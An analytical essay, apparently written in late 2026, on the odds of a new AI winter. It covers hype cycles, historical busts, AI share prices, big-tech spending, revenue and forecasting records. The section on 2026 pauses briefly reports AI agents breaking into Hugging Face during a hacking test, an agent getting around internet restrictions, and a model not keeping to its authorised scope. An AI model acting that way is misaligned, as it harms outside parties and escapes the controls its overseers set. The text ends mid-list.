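The most important change is that leading AI companies now earn tens of billions of dollars a year from millions of separate customers. A critic like Lighthill could close a British laboratory by persuading one council, but nobody is in a position to persuade so many customers to cancel.

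Each buyer of an expert system had to keep its rules up to date, even though the system did only one job. The company that sells a language model pays for the improvements, and a customer can use the model for many jobs, starting with a cheap subscription and no AI staff. This removes the maintenance problem that ruined expert systems, though companies still have to check the output, much as the Air Force's translators did.

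Expert systems also had paying customers, so having them does not guarantee that AI will avoid another winter. Toosi and colleagues report that the AI industry was taking in billions of dollars by the late 1980s. The customers left when they compared the savings from expert systems with the full cost.

A few technology companies now pay for most of the large data centres, just as a few agencies once paid for most of the research. The companies compete, so each has a reason to keep spending while the others do. But they also watch the same evidence and answer to many of the same shareholders, so they might all cut back at about the same time.

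Forecasts with specific dates are back too, often with more careful wording. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that what he called powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. He will therefore not have broken a promise if it comes later, but investors may remember only the date.

One recent case suggests that the field can survive a broken promise better than it once could. In October 2022, Chawla and colleagues warned that the failure of a flagship such as self-driving cars could cause another AI winter. Later that month, Argo AI, a self-driving company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, shut down. ChatGPT was released a month later, and investment in AI soared. Self-driving vehicles were also a flagship in 1983, but in 2022 the field had other products for investors to fund. This was partly luck, and the next disappointment may not come just before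 a successful product.

### Is there a law of hype cycles?

Some people expect another winter only because they think hype always ends in one. Toosi and colleagues divide the history of AI into three cycles of summer and winter, with the present boom as the third. The consultancy Gartner has drawn a similar curve for new technologies since 1995. On this curve, expectations rise to a peak, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment", then recover slowly as people learn what the technology is good for.

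Gartner's analysts place technologies on the curve by judgement, so their charts aren't evidence that technologies actually follow it. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. Of more than 200 technologies, over 50 appeared in only one year. Only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, moved along the curve even roughly as predicted.

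The Economist did its own analysis in 2024 and called the cycle rare. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to disappointment to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough of disappointment never recover. If both estimates cover the same technologies, the fifth that recovered are four-tenths of those that fell, so about half of all the technologies fell into the trough.

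That is far too weak for a law. It also gives no dates, and a trough for one technology needn't be a winter for the whole field. Expert systems rose, fell and never regained their former standing. Neural networks and machine translation each spent decades out of favour before returning. Gartner's curve has one peak and one trough, so it can't describe a field that has had more than one boom. Anyone who expects another AI winter needs a reason specific to the present boom, such as costs that customers won't cover or promises that the companies can't keep.

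## How a winter differs from a market crash, a plateau and a pause

Shares in AI companies fell steeply in October and November 2026, and Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost nearly half its market value. A fall in share prices is not necessarily the start of an AI winter, because a boom can run into trouble in several ways, which differ in what falls.

| Event | What falls | What can carry on |
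|---|---|---|
| Market crash | Share prices, within days or months | Research, sales and construction |
| Plateau | The growth of capability, to about zero | Spending and sales |
| Pause | Work that developers halt on purpose | Funding and demand |
| AI winter | Funding and interest together, for years | Some progress in capability |

When one investor sells Nvidia shares to another, Nvidia receives nothing at any price, so a crash doesn't take money directly from the company. A crash hurts a company only when it needs new money, because investors then pay less for new shares and lenders charge more. It therefore does the most damage to companies whose revenue doesn't cover their spending.

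A plateau needn't reduce funding at once. If models stopped improving tomorrow, companies could still spend years finding uses for the ones they have. A pause is easier to reverse than a winter, a crash or a plateau, because developers keep their chips, staff and methods and can start again when they choose.

One of these events can cause another. A plateau might disappoint investors and lead them to sell, causing a crash. The crash could then make new data centres harder to finance, and several years of that would be a winter. But each step can happen without leading to the next.

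### Railways and optical fibre

In the 1840s, British investors rushed to buy shares in new railway companies. They usually paid a small deposit, and the company could demand the rest as it built the line. Share prices peaked in 1845 and had fallen about two-thirds by 1850. Construction spending didn't peak until 1847, partly because Parliament had already approved the routes and shareholders were legally bound to pay what they owed. By 1850, construction spending had also fallen by more than half.

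Over the same five years, the network grew from about 2,400 miles to about 6,100, and passenger numbers roughly doubled. Railways were as useful as most people had expected. Investors lost money because they had paid for too many lines, some of which competed for the same traffic.

This was half of a winter, because funding collapsed for years but the public used railways more than ever. Railway engineers looking for work in 1850 would still have suffered from the lack of funding.

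The dot-com bust followed a similar course. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Telecom companies had borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, encouraged by a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It was doubling about once a year, which multiplies traffic by eight over three years, while doubling every 100 days would multiply it by nearly 2,000. Most of the fibre lay unused, and WorldCom, one of the companies that had spread the claim, filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

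For trend extrapolation, this is the more worrying of the two cases. Internet traffic was growing exponentially and kept growing through the bust. Someone who extrapolated the actual trend in 2000 would have been right about the technology but could still have lost nearly everything on telecom shares, because the share prices were based on much faster growth.

During the dot-com boom, Cisco, which made the equipment that directs internet traffic, was in much the same position as Nvidia is now. Its sales had passed their boom-time level by 2005, but its share price didn't return to its 2000 peak until December 2025.

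An AI bust would leave less behind than the telecom bust did. Fibre lasts for decades, so later companies could buy it cheaply. Alphabet, Google's parent company, says that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of about six years (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The rest goes on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. The buildings and their power connections would still be valuable after a bust, but most of the computers would soon be out of date.

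### The fall in AI shares

Nvidia's market value reached a record $5.78 trillion on 6 October. By 20 November, its shares were down 47.5%, according to Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. The Nasdaq Composite was down 17.9%. The S&P 500, which covers large American companies of all kinds, was down 11.6%, just enough for what investors call a correction.

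Some of Nvidia's fall was specific to the company. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down on 12 November during a scandal. When the board reinstated him on 23 November, Nvidia's market value rose by nearly $1 trillion in a day, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*. That was about a third of what it had lost, though some of the gain was lost again within two days.

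The scandal can't explain the whole fall, because the shares had already dropped about 24% by 5 November, a week before Huang left. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record* attributes the earlier fall mainly to doubts about whether AI infrastructure will earn enough to justify its cost. Rising interest rates and the prospect of tighter controls on chip exports made it worse.

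Prices then partly recovered. By 1 December Nvidia was about 34% below its record, and the S&P 500 was still up about 8% for the year, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). Three days later Nvidia was down another 8.1% with an hour of trading left, as Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports. CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents them out, was down 12%.

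Investors still put new money into AI during this period. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, more than any company had before, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Existing shareholders sold some of the shares, so Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. It raised another $26 billion privately.

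The price shows that investors had become more cautious. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, and at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after the market fell on 5 November. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. They briefly fell below that price the following week, but by 3 December they were 45% above it. Neither movement changed how much money Anthropic had raised.

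One well-known AI company did fail that autumn. Character.AI, which lets people create chatbots with invented personalities, filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October. Its service kept running while it looked for a buyer.

Some of Character.AI's troubles were specific to the company. Families had sued it, claiming that their teenage children had harmed themselves or died by suicide after using its chatbots, and several states had also sued. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the company settled several of the family cases early in the year. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company also told the court that its high costs had contributed to its inability to generate enough cash, even though it described its user base as large and engaged.

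### What the largest companies are spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent just over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, which was 84% more than a year earlier and a record. Fitzgerald compares what they expected to spend for the year in January with what they expected in October:

| Company | January forecast ($ billion) | October forecast ($ billion) |
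|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (an estimate) | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

The total is approximate. Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so its figure may cover different months. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its latest forecast by $5 billion because of late deliveries, but Love and Soper (2026), in *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth*, report that Microsoft and Meta both left their plans unchanged. The total also includes some spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

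The companies do not appear to be retreating, and they expect to spend more in 2027. Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet's finance chief said its capital expenditure would increase significantly. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion together. Bank of America estimates that the large cloud companies will spend up to $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

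The four companies are running short of spare cash to pay for it. Their combined free cash flow, which is the money from operations minus capital expenditure, was about $62 billion in the year to September, 70% less than in the year before. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's was minus $9.07 billion, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. The previous quarter was the first time Alphabet had negative free cash flow in its 22 years as a public company.

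The record quarter ended on 30 September, six days before Nvidia's shares peaked, so its figures can't show whether the crash reduced spending. The next few quarters may not show much either, because the technology companies have already committed money to future purchases. Railway construction peaked two years after railway shares did for the same reason. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its capital expenditure for 2026. If the companies lost confidence this winter, their spending might not fall until 2028.

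### Whether revenue can repay the spending

Gary Marcus, in his essay *The great Generative AI unraveling* (13 November 2026), and the technology writer Ed Zitron both say it can't. In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble* (2025), Zitron put the AI spending of five large technology companies at more than $560 billion over two years and their AI revenue at about $35 billion.

A rough calculation for 2026 also helps their case. Suppose the four companies spend $730 billion, divided in the same way as Alphabet's, and that servers last six years and buildings 20:

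servers: 65% × $730 billion / 6 = $79 billion a year

buildings: 35% × $730 billion / 20 = $13 billion a year

The companies then have to earn $92 billion a year to recover their 2026 spending alone, before they pay for electricity and staff or make a profit. If they spent $1 trillion a year for the next six years, the annual cost of wear and ageing on the equipment would reach about $755 billion.

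OpenAI is the sceptics' best example. It ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own target, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The report relies on unnamed sources, and Reuters couldn't immediately confirm it. In October, according to The Paypers, OpenAI had reportedly told investors to expect $70 billion by year-end. To meet that figure, it would need to grow by 40% in December.

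OpenAI has also agreed to buy around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. If its revenue stayed at $50 billion a year for four years, it would take in $200 billion, which together with the $130 billion would pay for less than half of that computing. To pay for all of it without raising more money, OpenAI would need its revenue to grow by about 50% a year and would have to spend every dollar on computing.

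Growth of 50% a year is less absurd than it sounds, because OpenAI has grown far faster until now. But two flat months are a poor start, and the company can't realistically spend everything on computing. It will more likely raise more money, delay some purchases, or both.

Marcus has argued for several years that rival companies would build similar models and have to compete on price, leaving little profit for any of them. There are signs of this in The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*, which reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both cut prices on some models. OpenAI says its cuts increased usage, which could make up for the lower prices, but its flat revenue suggests that the extra usage hasn't done so yet.

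Anthropic's results are the strongest evidence against the sceptics' view. Its revenue rose from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same months of 2026 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). These figures come from its filing with the American securities regulator, so they are more reliable than leaks about annualised revenue. The 2026 figure is almost as large as Zitron's figure for the combined AI revenue of five giant companies, though the two don't measure quite the same thing.

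Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). The same report says Anthropic spent about $5 billion on infrastructure and computing that quarter, roughly half of Epoch AI's figure.

OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue for the quarter and steep operating losses, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. Some of OpenAI's trouble may be that customers prefer its rival, which would be bad for OpenAI's investors but wouldn't be a loss of interest in AI.

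The companies that rent out computing are also selling far more of it. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48% to $33.2 billion. Their combined revenue was about $26 billion higher than in the same quarter of 2025, or about $105 billion higher at a yearly rate. That is more than the $92 billion a year that all four companies together need to recoup their 2026 spending.

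Cloud revenue isn't all profit or all from AI, and some of it comes from AI companies that are spending their investors' money. The investors who put $26 billion of private funding into Anthropic included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, all of which sell chips or computing to AI companies. If a supplier gives a customer $1 billion and the customer spends it on the supplier's chips, the supplier records $1 billion in sales, but no outside customer has paid for anything. This arrangement, called circular financing, makes demand look stronger than it is and could quickly turn a fall in investment into a fall in revenue.

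Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from people and companies that use its models and have little reason to support Nvidia's share price, so circular financing can't explain that revenue. These customers may still be experimenting and could cut back later, as buyers of expert systems did, but they are spending much more than a year ago.

The sceptics are therefore wrong if they mean that nobody will pay much for AI, but they may well be right that revenue won't grow fast enough to repay everything the companies plan to spend. At $1 trillion a year, AI revenue has to keep rising very quickly for several more years. If it only doubled when investors had expected it to quadruple, many of them would lose money even though AI sales were still growing every year.

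### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped work on purpose several times in 2026. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then began a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026). After an agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing that involved tool use by its most capable models.

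OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

These were real pauses, but they were short or covered only part of the work. OpenAI had released another model, GPT-6.2, by early December. The pauses also did not stop investors from funding AI. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and two months later his company held the largest initial public offering in history, by value of shares sold. On the day of the listing he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe.

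A longer pause could still reduce investment while capability rises. A developer might have a much better model but be unwilling to release it. Its customers would then keep using the old one, and its revenue would stop growing while it still owed rent and interest. If servers last six years, a one-year pause also uses up a sixth of their working life.

Something like this may have happened to OpenAI in the autumn, when it withheld one model and its revenue stopped growing. The evidence for a connection is weak. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed the slowdown largely on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI did release.

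### Resistance to data centres

Voters and governments can also halt construction, even if developers want to continue. Voters overwhelmingly backed moratoriums on data centres in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, according to Bomey. IBTimes UK reports that the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, which could bring closer scrutiny of new projects. In September the Senate had blocked the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have made the owners of large data centres pay for more of the electricity infrastructure they need.

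So far this resistance hasn't visibly reduced the largest companies' spending plans. They can build where they are still welcome or pay more for electricity. If enough places refused, capital expenditure would have to fall regardless of customer demand. Models could still improve, because researchers would find better algorithms and companies could replace old chips with faster ones in existing buildings.

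Such a ban would look the same as a winter in the investment figures, but the cost of renting chips would help to tell them apart. If a ban kept new data centres from opening while demand grew, customers would compete for the existing ones and rents would rise. In a winter, demand would fall and owners would have to rent out their chips cheaply. The price of a given level of AI performance is a less useful sign, because better algorithms push it down even during a boom.

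A crash would look different because companies that depend on borrowing, such as CoreWeave, would have to cut back first, while Microsoft, which had strong cash flow, could continue. This had begun to happen on a small scale by December. OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. The smaller round would still be very large, but the reduction shows how falling share prices can affect a company that isn't publicly traded.

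### Which definitions the events meet

By early December 2026, shares of Nvidia and other chip companies had crashed. The market as a whole had a correction rather than a crash, and then recovered part of the loss.

There had been pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, though no general halt to AI development.

There was no good evidence of a plateau. A lukewarm reception for GPT-6.2 is evidence about only one product, and METR's results from November suggest that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

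There was no AI winter. The largest companies had just reported record spending and planned to increase it, Anthropic's revenue was growing very quickly, and investors had just bought shares in a record sale. Even if spending had fallen, two bad months would have been too short to count as a winter.

Spending could fall sharply and still be above its level of a few years ago. The four largest companies' capital expenditure for the third quarter was 84% of their total for 2024, so that total was about $250 billion. If they halved their spending from its 2026 level, a fall as large as the one Grunewald counts as a winter, they would still spend about $365 billion a year, nearly 50% more than in 2024.

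## Estimates of the chance of a winter

Most predictions about an AI winter don't include a probability. One exception is an argument from early 2023 between William Eden, who expected a winter, and Erich Grunewald, who put the chance of one by 2030 at 5%. Enough time has passed to check several of their claims.

### Eden's case and Grunewald's reply

Eden made his case in a Twitter thread. He thought AI systems were too unreliable, because raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is far harder than getting to 99%, and most of the economy's value comes from parts that can't tolerate a 1% error rate. He also thought hardware had little room left to improve. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, looked weak to him, and he expected the world's supply of computing power to grow at most another 100-fold. Finally, he doubted that AI would make much money.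 Analysts had told him that a ChatGPT query cost three to five times as much as a Google search.

Grunewald replied on 27 March 2023. He disclosed that he worked on AI governance and would probably lose his job in a winter.

On reliability, Grunewald argued that people judge AI by the hardest things it can do, which it will always do badly, and forget the things it has learned to do well. In an older test, GPT-3 sorted lists of five single-digit numbers correctly 10 times out of 50, and never sorted a list of ten correctly. Grunewald gave ChatGPT five lists of ten, and it sorted all of them correctly. The sample is small, and a program that is right only 55% of the time would get all five right about once in every 20 such tests.

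He conceded more on driving, which involves many tasks. A car that handles each of 20 tasks correctly 99% of the time gets all of them right only 82% of the time. But mistakes can be fatal in few uses of a chatbot, so he expected people to tolerate more of them.

He used the trend in hardware prices to assess profit. If price-performance doubles every 2.1 years, a threefold gap in cost closes in 3.3 years and a fivefold gap in 4.9 years.

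He also built a simple model of when developers could train transformative AI. He guessed that this would take 10³⁵ FLOP with the methods of 2022, about 100 billion times as much as the largest models had used by then. He assumed that:

- the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 1.5 to 3.1 years until 2030, then half as fast
- better algorithms halve the computation needed every 6 to 38 months, which is 50% slower than the measured rate for image recognition
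- spending on the largest training run doubles every 6 to 10 months until it reaches $10 billion

The model gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040 and 80% by 2045.

A factor of 100 billion is about 37 doublings. Under these assumptions, cheaper hardware provides only 4 to 9 of them between 2022 and 2040, while better algorithms provide 6 to 36. The date therefore depends mostly on algorithms, and Moore's law matters much less than one would expect from the two men's argument.

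The model also contributes little to the 5%. Grunewald thought investors were paying for tools that would save labour within ten years, so they might not be disappointed if transformative AI failed to arrive.

He thought the most likely causes of a winter were that larger models would stop performing better, that models would never cope with situations unlike their training data, and that developers would run out of good data. He also said that strict laws, spectacular accidents, a war between great powers or a severe recession could cause one. He didn't estimate a separate probability for each cause, and he joked that his 5% estimate was as robust as one would expect from a blog post.

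### What counts as a fall of 50%

Grunewald's estimate depends heavily on his definition of a winter as a fall of at least 50% in annual global AI investment. He noted that investment in cryptocurrency companies fell 48% from 2018 to 2019. Many people called that a "crypto winter", but it would narrowly miss his threshold. He also noted that corporate investment in AI fell 49% from 2014 to 2015, and nobody calls that a winter.

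The 2015 fall doesn't appear in current figures. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, shows corporate AI investment rising from $19.0 billion in 2014 to $25.4 billion in 2015. The institute's figures for past years can change a lot between editions. In 2023 Quartz reported the institute's total for 2021 as $276.1 billion, and the 2026 edition gives $360.7 billion.

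The current figures contain a different fall, from 2021 to 2023. US consumer prices rose by about 12.4% over those two years, so the fall is larger after inflation:

| Measure | 2021 ($ billion) | 2023 ($ billion) | Fall | Fall after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment | 145.4 | 104.3 | 28% | 36% |
| All corporate deals | 360.7 | 201.0 | 44% | 50.4% |

By the last of these measures, an AI winter occurred between 2021 and 2023. ChatGPT came out in the middle of it, and Grunewald wrote his post near its lowest point.

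This drop wasn't a winter in any useful sense. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 58% of it, and most of the money in an acquisition goes to the previous owners, not into research. Interest rates were also rising. Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026), which presents the same data adjusted for inflation, warns that a few large deals can cause spikes. It also notes that the data exclude capital expenditure, public funding and publicly traded companies. The series therefore wouldn't record the lost spending if Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft stopped building data centres.

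Grunewald admitted that his definition was perhaps too inclusive, since he could imagine investment halving and transformative AI still arriving within five years. Because some halvings are not winters, his 5% estimate implies a lower chance of a real winter with a fall of that size. If half of all such falls lasted for years and also reduced public interest, the chance would be 2.5%.

### How their claims have held up

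Eden was wrong about the supply of computing power. According to the research chapter of Stanford HAI's report, the computing power behind leading models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Four years at that rate multiplies it by 119, already more than the hundredfold growth he allowed for the whole world. But most of the growth came from higher spending rather than cheaper chips, so he had a point about Moore's law. Almost all of this computing power also depends on one chip manufacturer in Taiwan, and Eden had warned that a war there could cut off supply.

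Grunewald was more accurate about reliability. According to Stanford HAI, AI systems still fail roughly one attempt in three on structured benchmarks, and at OpenAI the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time barely grew between March and October 2026. But he wrongly expected unreliability to keep customers away. When he wrote, OpenAI reportedly expected $1 billion of revenue by 2024. Its annualised revenue in November 2026 was $50 billion.

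Grunewald was right about demand but too optimistic about profit. He expected ChatGPT and similar products to be profitable by 2025, but OpenAI still had steep operating losses in late 2026. He correctly identified Character.AI as possibly overhyped, and said that the failure of such companies wouldn't lead to a winter. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection three and a half years later, a month before Anthropic's record share sale.

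His example of a wall was a GPT-5 that used far more computing power than GPT-4 but was not very impressive. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and many people were unimpressed. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025) traces that autumn's talk of a winter to this disappointment and to an MIT study claiming that 95% of organisations saw no measurable return on their AI spending. The Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund both warned of a bubble. Fortune (2025) described corporate projects stuck at the pilot stage and closer scrutiny of start-ups.

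Corporate AI investment for 2025 nevertheless came to $581.7 billion, up 130% from 2024. A disappointing product and warnings from central banks did not drive investors away. This wasn't a full test of Grunewald's first route, though, because GPT-5 was close to METR's trend line and progress hadn't stopped.

His assumption that investors are betting on useful tools has become weaker. It was reasonable in 2023, because a few hundred million dollars was then a large investment in an AI company. Four companies are likely to spend $1 trillion in 2027, so useful tools may no longer be enough to satisfy investors.

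### A base rate

Another way to estimate the chance of a winter is to ignore the arguments and count past cases. By the usual dates, two winters began in the 70 years from 1956 to 2025:

2 / 70 = 2.9% a year

1 − (1 − 0.029)⁴ = 11% over four years

The same method would have given about 19% for the period from Grunewald's post to 2030, nearly four times his estimate of 5%. Anyone who accepts his estimate must therefore believe that conditions have changed a lot since the 1980s.

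Two cases are too few for a precise estimate. If winters begin at random with a constant yearly chance, two in 70 years is compatible with a rate of about 0.35% to 10% a year (a 95% interval). The chance of a winter beginning within four years could then be from 1% to 34%.

People also disagree about what counts as an AI winter. *AI winter* mentions several smaller winters besides the two major ones. Mind Matters' *AI Winter Is Coming* (2018) claims that research funding has collapsed roughly every decade since the late 1960s. Haigh, by contrast, doubts that the 1970s had a winter. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies, also recognises only the winter of the late 1980s. Its evidence includes attendance at the main American AI conference, which fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993.

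| What counts | Cases | Chance a year | Chance over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the late 1980s | 1 in 70 years | 1.4% | 6% |
| The two usual winters | 2 in 70 years | 2.9% | 11% |
| The same two, counting boom years only | 2 in 40 years | 5% | 19% |
| Investment halving after inflation, 2013–2025 | 1 in 12 years | 8.3% | 29% |
| A collapse every decade | 1 in 10 years | 10% | 34% |

The estimate can also depend on the start date. There have been no winters in the 32 years since 1994, so the observed rate for that period is zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one to the number of winters and two to the number of years. That gives 1/34, or 2.9% a year, which happens to match the rate since 1956.

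The third row is probably the best starting point, because a winter has to follow a boom and the world is in one now. The boom years in that row are 1956–1974, 1981–1987 and 2012–2025. Leaving out the doubtful winter of the 1970s would lower the four-year figure from 19% to about 10%. A reasonable estimate of the chance that a winter begins by the end of 2030 is therefore 10% to 20%, before adjusting for how the present boom differs from earlier ones. AI's millions of paying customers are a reason to lower that estimate, though the amount of revenue needed to repay the spending is a reason to raise it. A halving of some measure of AI investment is considerably more likely than a winter.

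### Does money leave AI or move within it?

The Chinese study gives a reason for a lower estimate. Its researchers, who publish as Dongcha Beating, sorted the companies into themes such as computer vision, self-driving cars and language models, then added up each theme's funding by year. They could compare a theme's funding with the previous year's in 84 cases, and in 14 of these it had fallen by more than half. The largest annual fall in total private AI investment after 2013 was 22%, in 2022. The researchers conclude that investors move between themes but don't leave AI.

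Grunewald used the self-driving car industry's healthy funding in 2021 to argue that missed promises needn't cause a collapse. Funding had collapsed by the year he wrote, but it then recovered completely. In 2025 dollars, self-driving car companies in the database raised $11.1 billion in 2021, $1.7 billion in 2023 and $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026.

There are reasons to be cautious about the study. Nobody seems to have reviewed it independently, and its researchers chose the companies themselves, largely from industry rankings, stock-exchange listings and databases of failed start-ups. It covers 1,742 funding rounds and valuations over several decades, whereas Stanford HAI counts 5,505 private investments in AI in 2025 alone.

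Yearly totals also can't show that the same money moved from one theme to another. Between 2021 and 2023, private investment in AI fell by $41 billion. Developers of leading models raised $18 billion in 2023, according to Huxiu, up from about $1 billion in 2022. Even if all $18 billion came from investors who had given up on other themes, much of the money that had funded those themes still left AI for a while.

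Moving money between themes protects the field only if the themes are similar in size and fail at different times. In the first eleven months of 2026, developers of leading models raised $294 billion, nearly seven times as much as self-driving cars, AI chips and AI drug discovery combined. AI companies also received 83% of American venture capital, up from 35% in 2021. If investors lost faith in language models now, no other part of AI would be large enough to absorb the money.

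### The record of both sides

People have predicted an AI winter many times since 2018. In May of that year, the computer-vision researcher Filip Piekniewski published a blog post called *AI Winter Is Well on Its Way*. He compared predicting a winter to predicting a stock-market crash, which is almost certain to happen eventually, but it is impossible to predict when. Mind Matters also predicted a winter that autumn, partly because self-driving cars were late.

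A year later, Mind Matters' *Just a light frost—or AI winter?* said that the field was already cooling. It quoted Facebook's director of AI, who said that the field would hit a wall at some point and "in many ways we already have". OpenAI released GPT-3 about six months afterwards.

Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. Its claim was about methods rather than funding, but Marcus later titled a post "First sign of GenAI winter". One reader agreed, contrasting $50 billion of investment with $3 billion of revenue. Anthropic alone had eleven times that much revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

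| Prediction | Year | Corporate AI investment that year ($ billion) | Two years later ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piekniewski, Mind Matters | 2018 | 79.6 | 221.9 |
| Mind Matters again | 2019 | 103.3 | 360.7 |
| Marcus | 2022 | 253.3 | 253.0 |
| Eden | 2023 | 201.0 | 581.7 |

In 2021, AI Futures' *AI Winter Is Coming?* observed that, judging by the amount of money invested, winter seemed "quite distant". Investment began to decline after that year, and Marcus and Eden both wrote during the decline. Investment fell by about 21% from 2022 to 2023, returned to its 2022 level in 2024, and more than doubled in 2025.

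This is a poor record, but most years have no winter, so a prediction of no winter, like Shakirov's, is usually right. The absence of a winter would not discredit a forecaster who had given a 10% chance each time. It does count against the people who called a winter "well on its way", although most of them gave no deadline and can still say that it is coming.

Forecasts of human-level AI have done no better, and Shakirov's was one of many that failed. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions going back to 1950. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away, regardless of the decade in which they were made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but AI Impacts later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed.

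Companies' promises about particular products have mostly failed too. The Chinese researchers collected 239 public promises and predictions with a target year and give outcomes for 124. Only 13 came true on time, 5 came true late, and 17 came partly true. The other 89 remain unfulfilled, and half of those have already taken at least 3.7 times as long as promised. Elon Musk made 78 of the 239, so the sample depends heavily on one person.

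Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field. They also report that the median date in a large survey of AI researchers moved 13 years closer when the survey was repeated a year later. Opinions that change so quickly are an unreliable basis for forecasting what investors will do.

### Current forecasts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts from many countries and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, treats a slowdown or plateau before 2030 as plausible, for instance because of shortages of data or energy. It also treats steady progress and dramatic acceleration as plausible. A plateau wouldn't necessarily be a winter.

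Forecasting websites have few questions specifically about a winter. One on Metaculus, *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"* (Anthony, 2018), asked for the value of a specially made index at the end of 2021. The 79 forecasters' combined prediction was −0.632, and the result was −0.5. Investment peaked that year, so the question ended just before it could test whether they could predict a fall.

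Metaculus' *What will be total annual investment (in 2021 USD) in AI companies* (2022) is more useful. Its forecasters' median for 2032 is $1.94 trillion, about four times the 2025 total after adjusting for inflation. They expect growth, but a median for a single year doesn't show how likely they think investment is to halve before then.

In April 2026, *Will there be an AI bubble before 2030?* stood at 65% on Manifold, where users bet with play money. The question would resolve yes if economists agreed that markets significantly overvalued AI companies at some point in the decade, which could happen without a lasting fall in funding. Another Manifold question, *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?*, requires a "sustained" downturn. One trader complained that this could mean a fall of 34% for two months or of 50% for more than six, and that the odds depended on which was meant.

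*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a wager between Remmelt and Marcus, a market trader (not Gary Marcus), on a crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt pays $5,000 if there is no crash and receives $25,000 if there is one, so the bet breaks even if the probability of a crash is 5/30, or 16.7%. Remmelt thought his chance of winning was about 25%, and Marcus thought it was about 4%.

They defined a crash as at least two of the following:

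- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million
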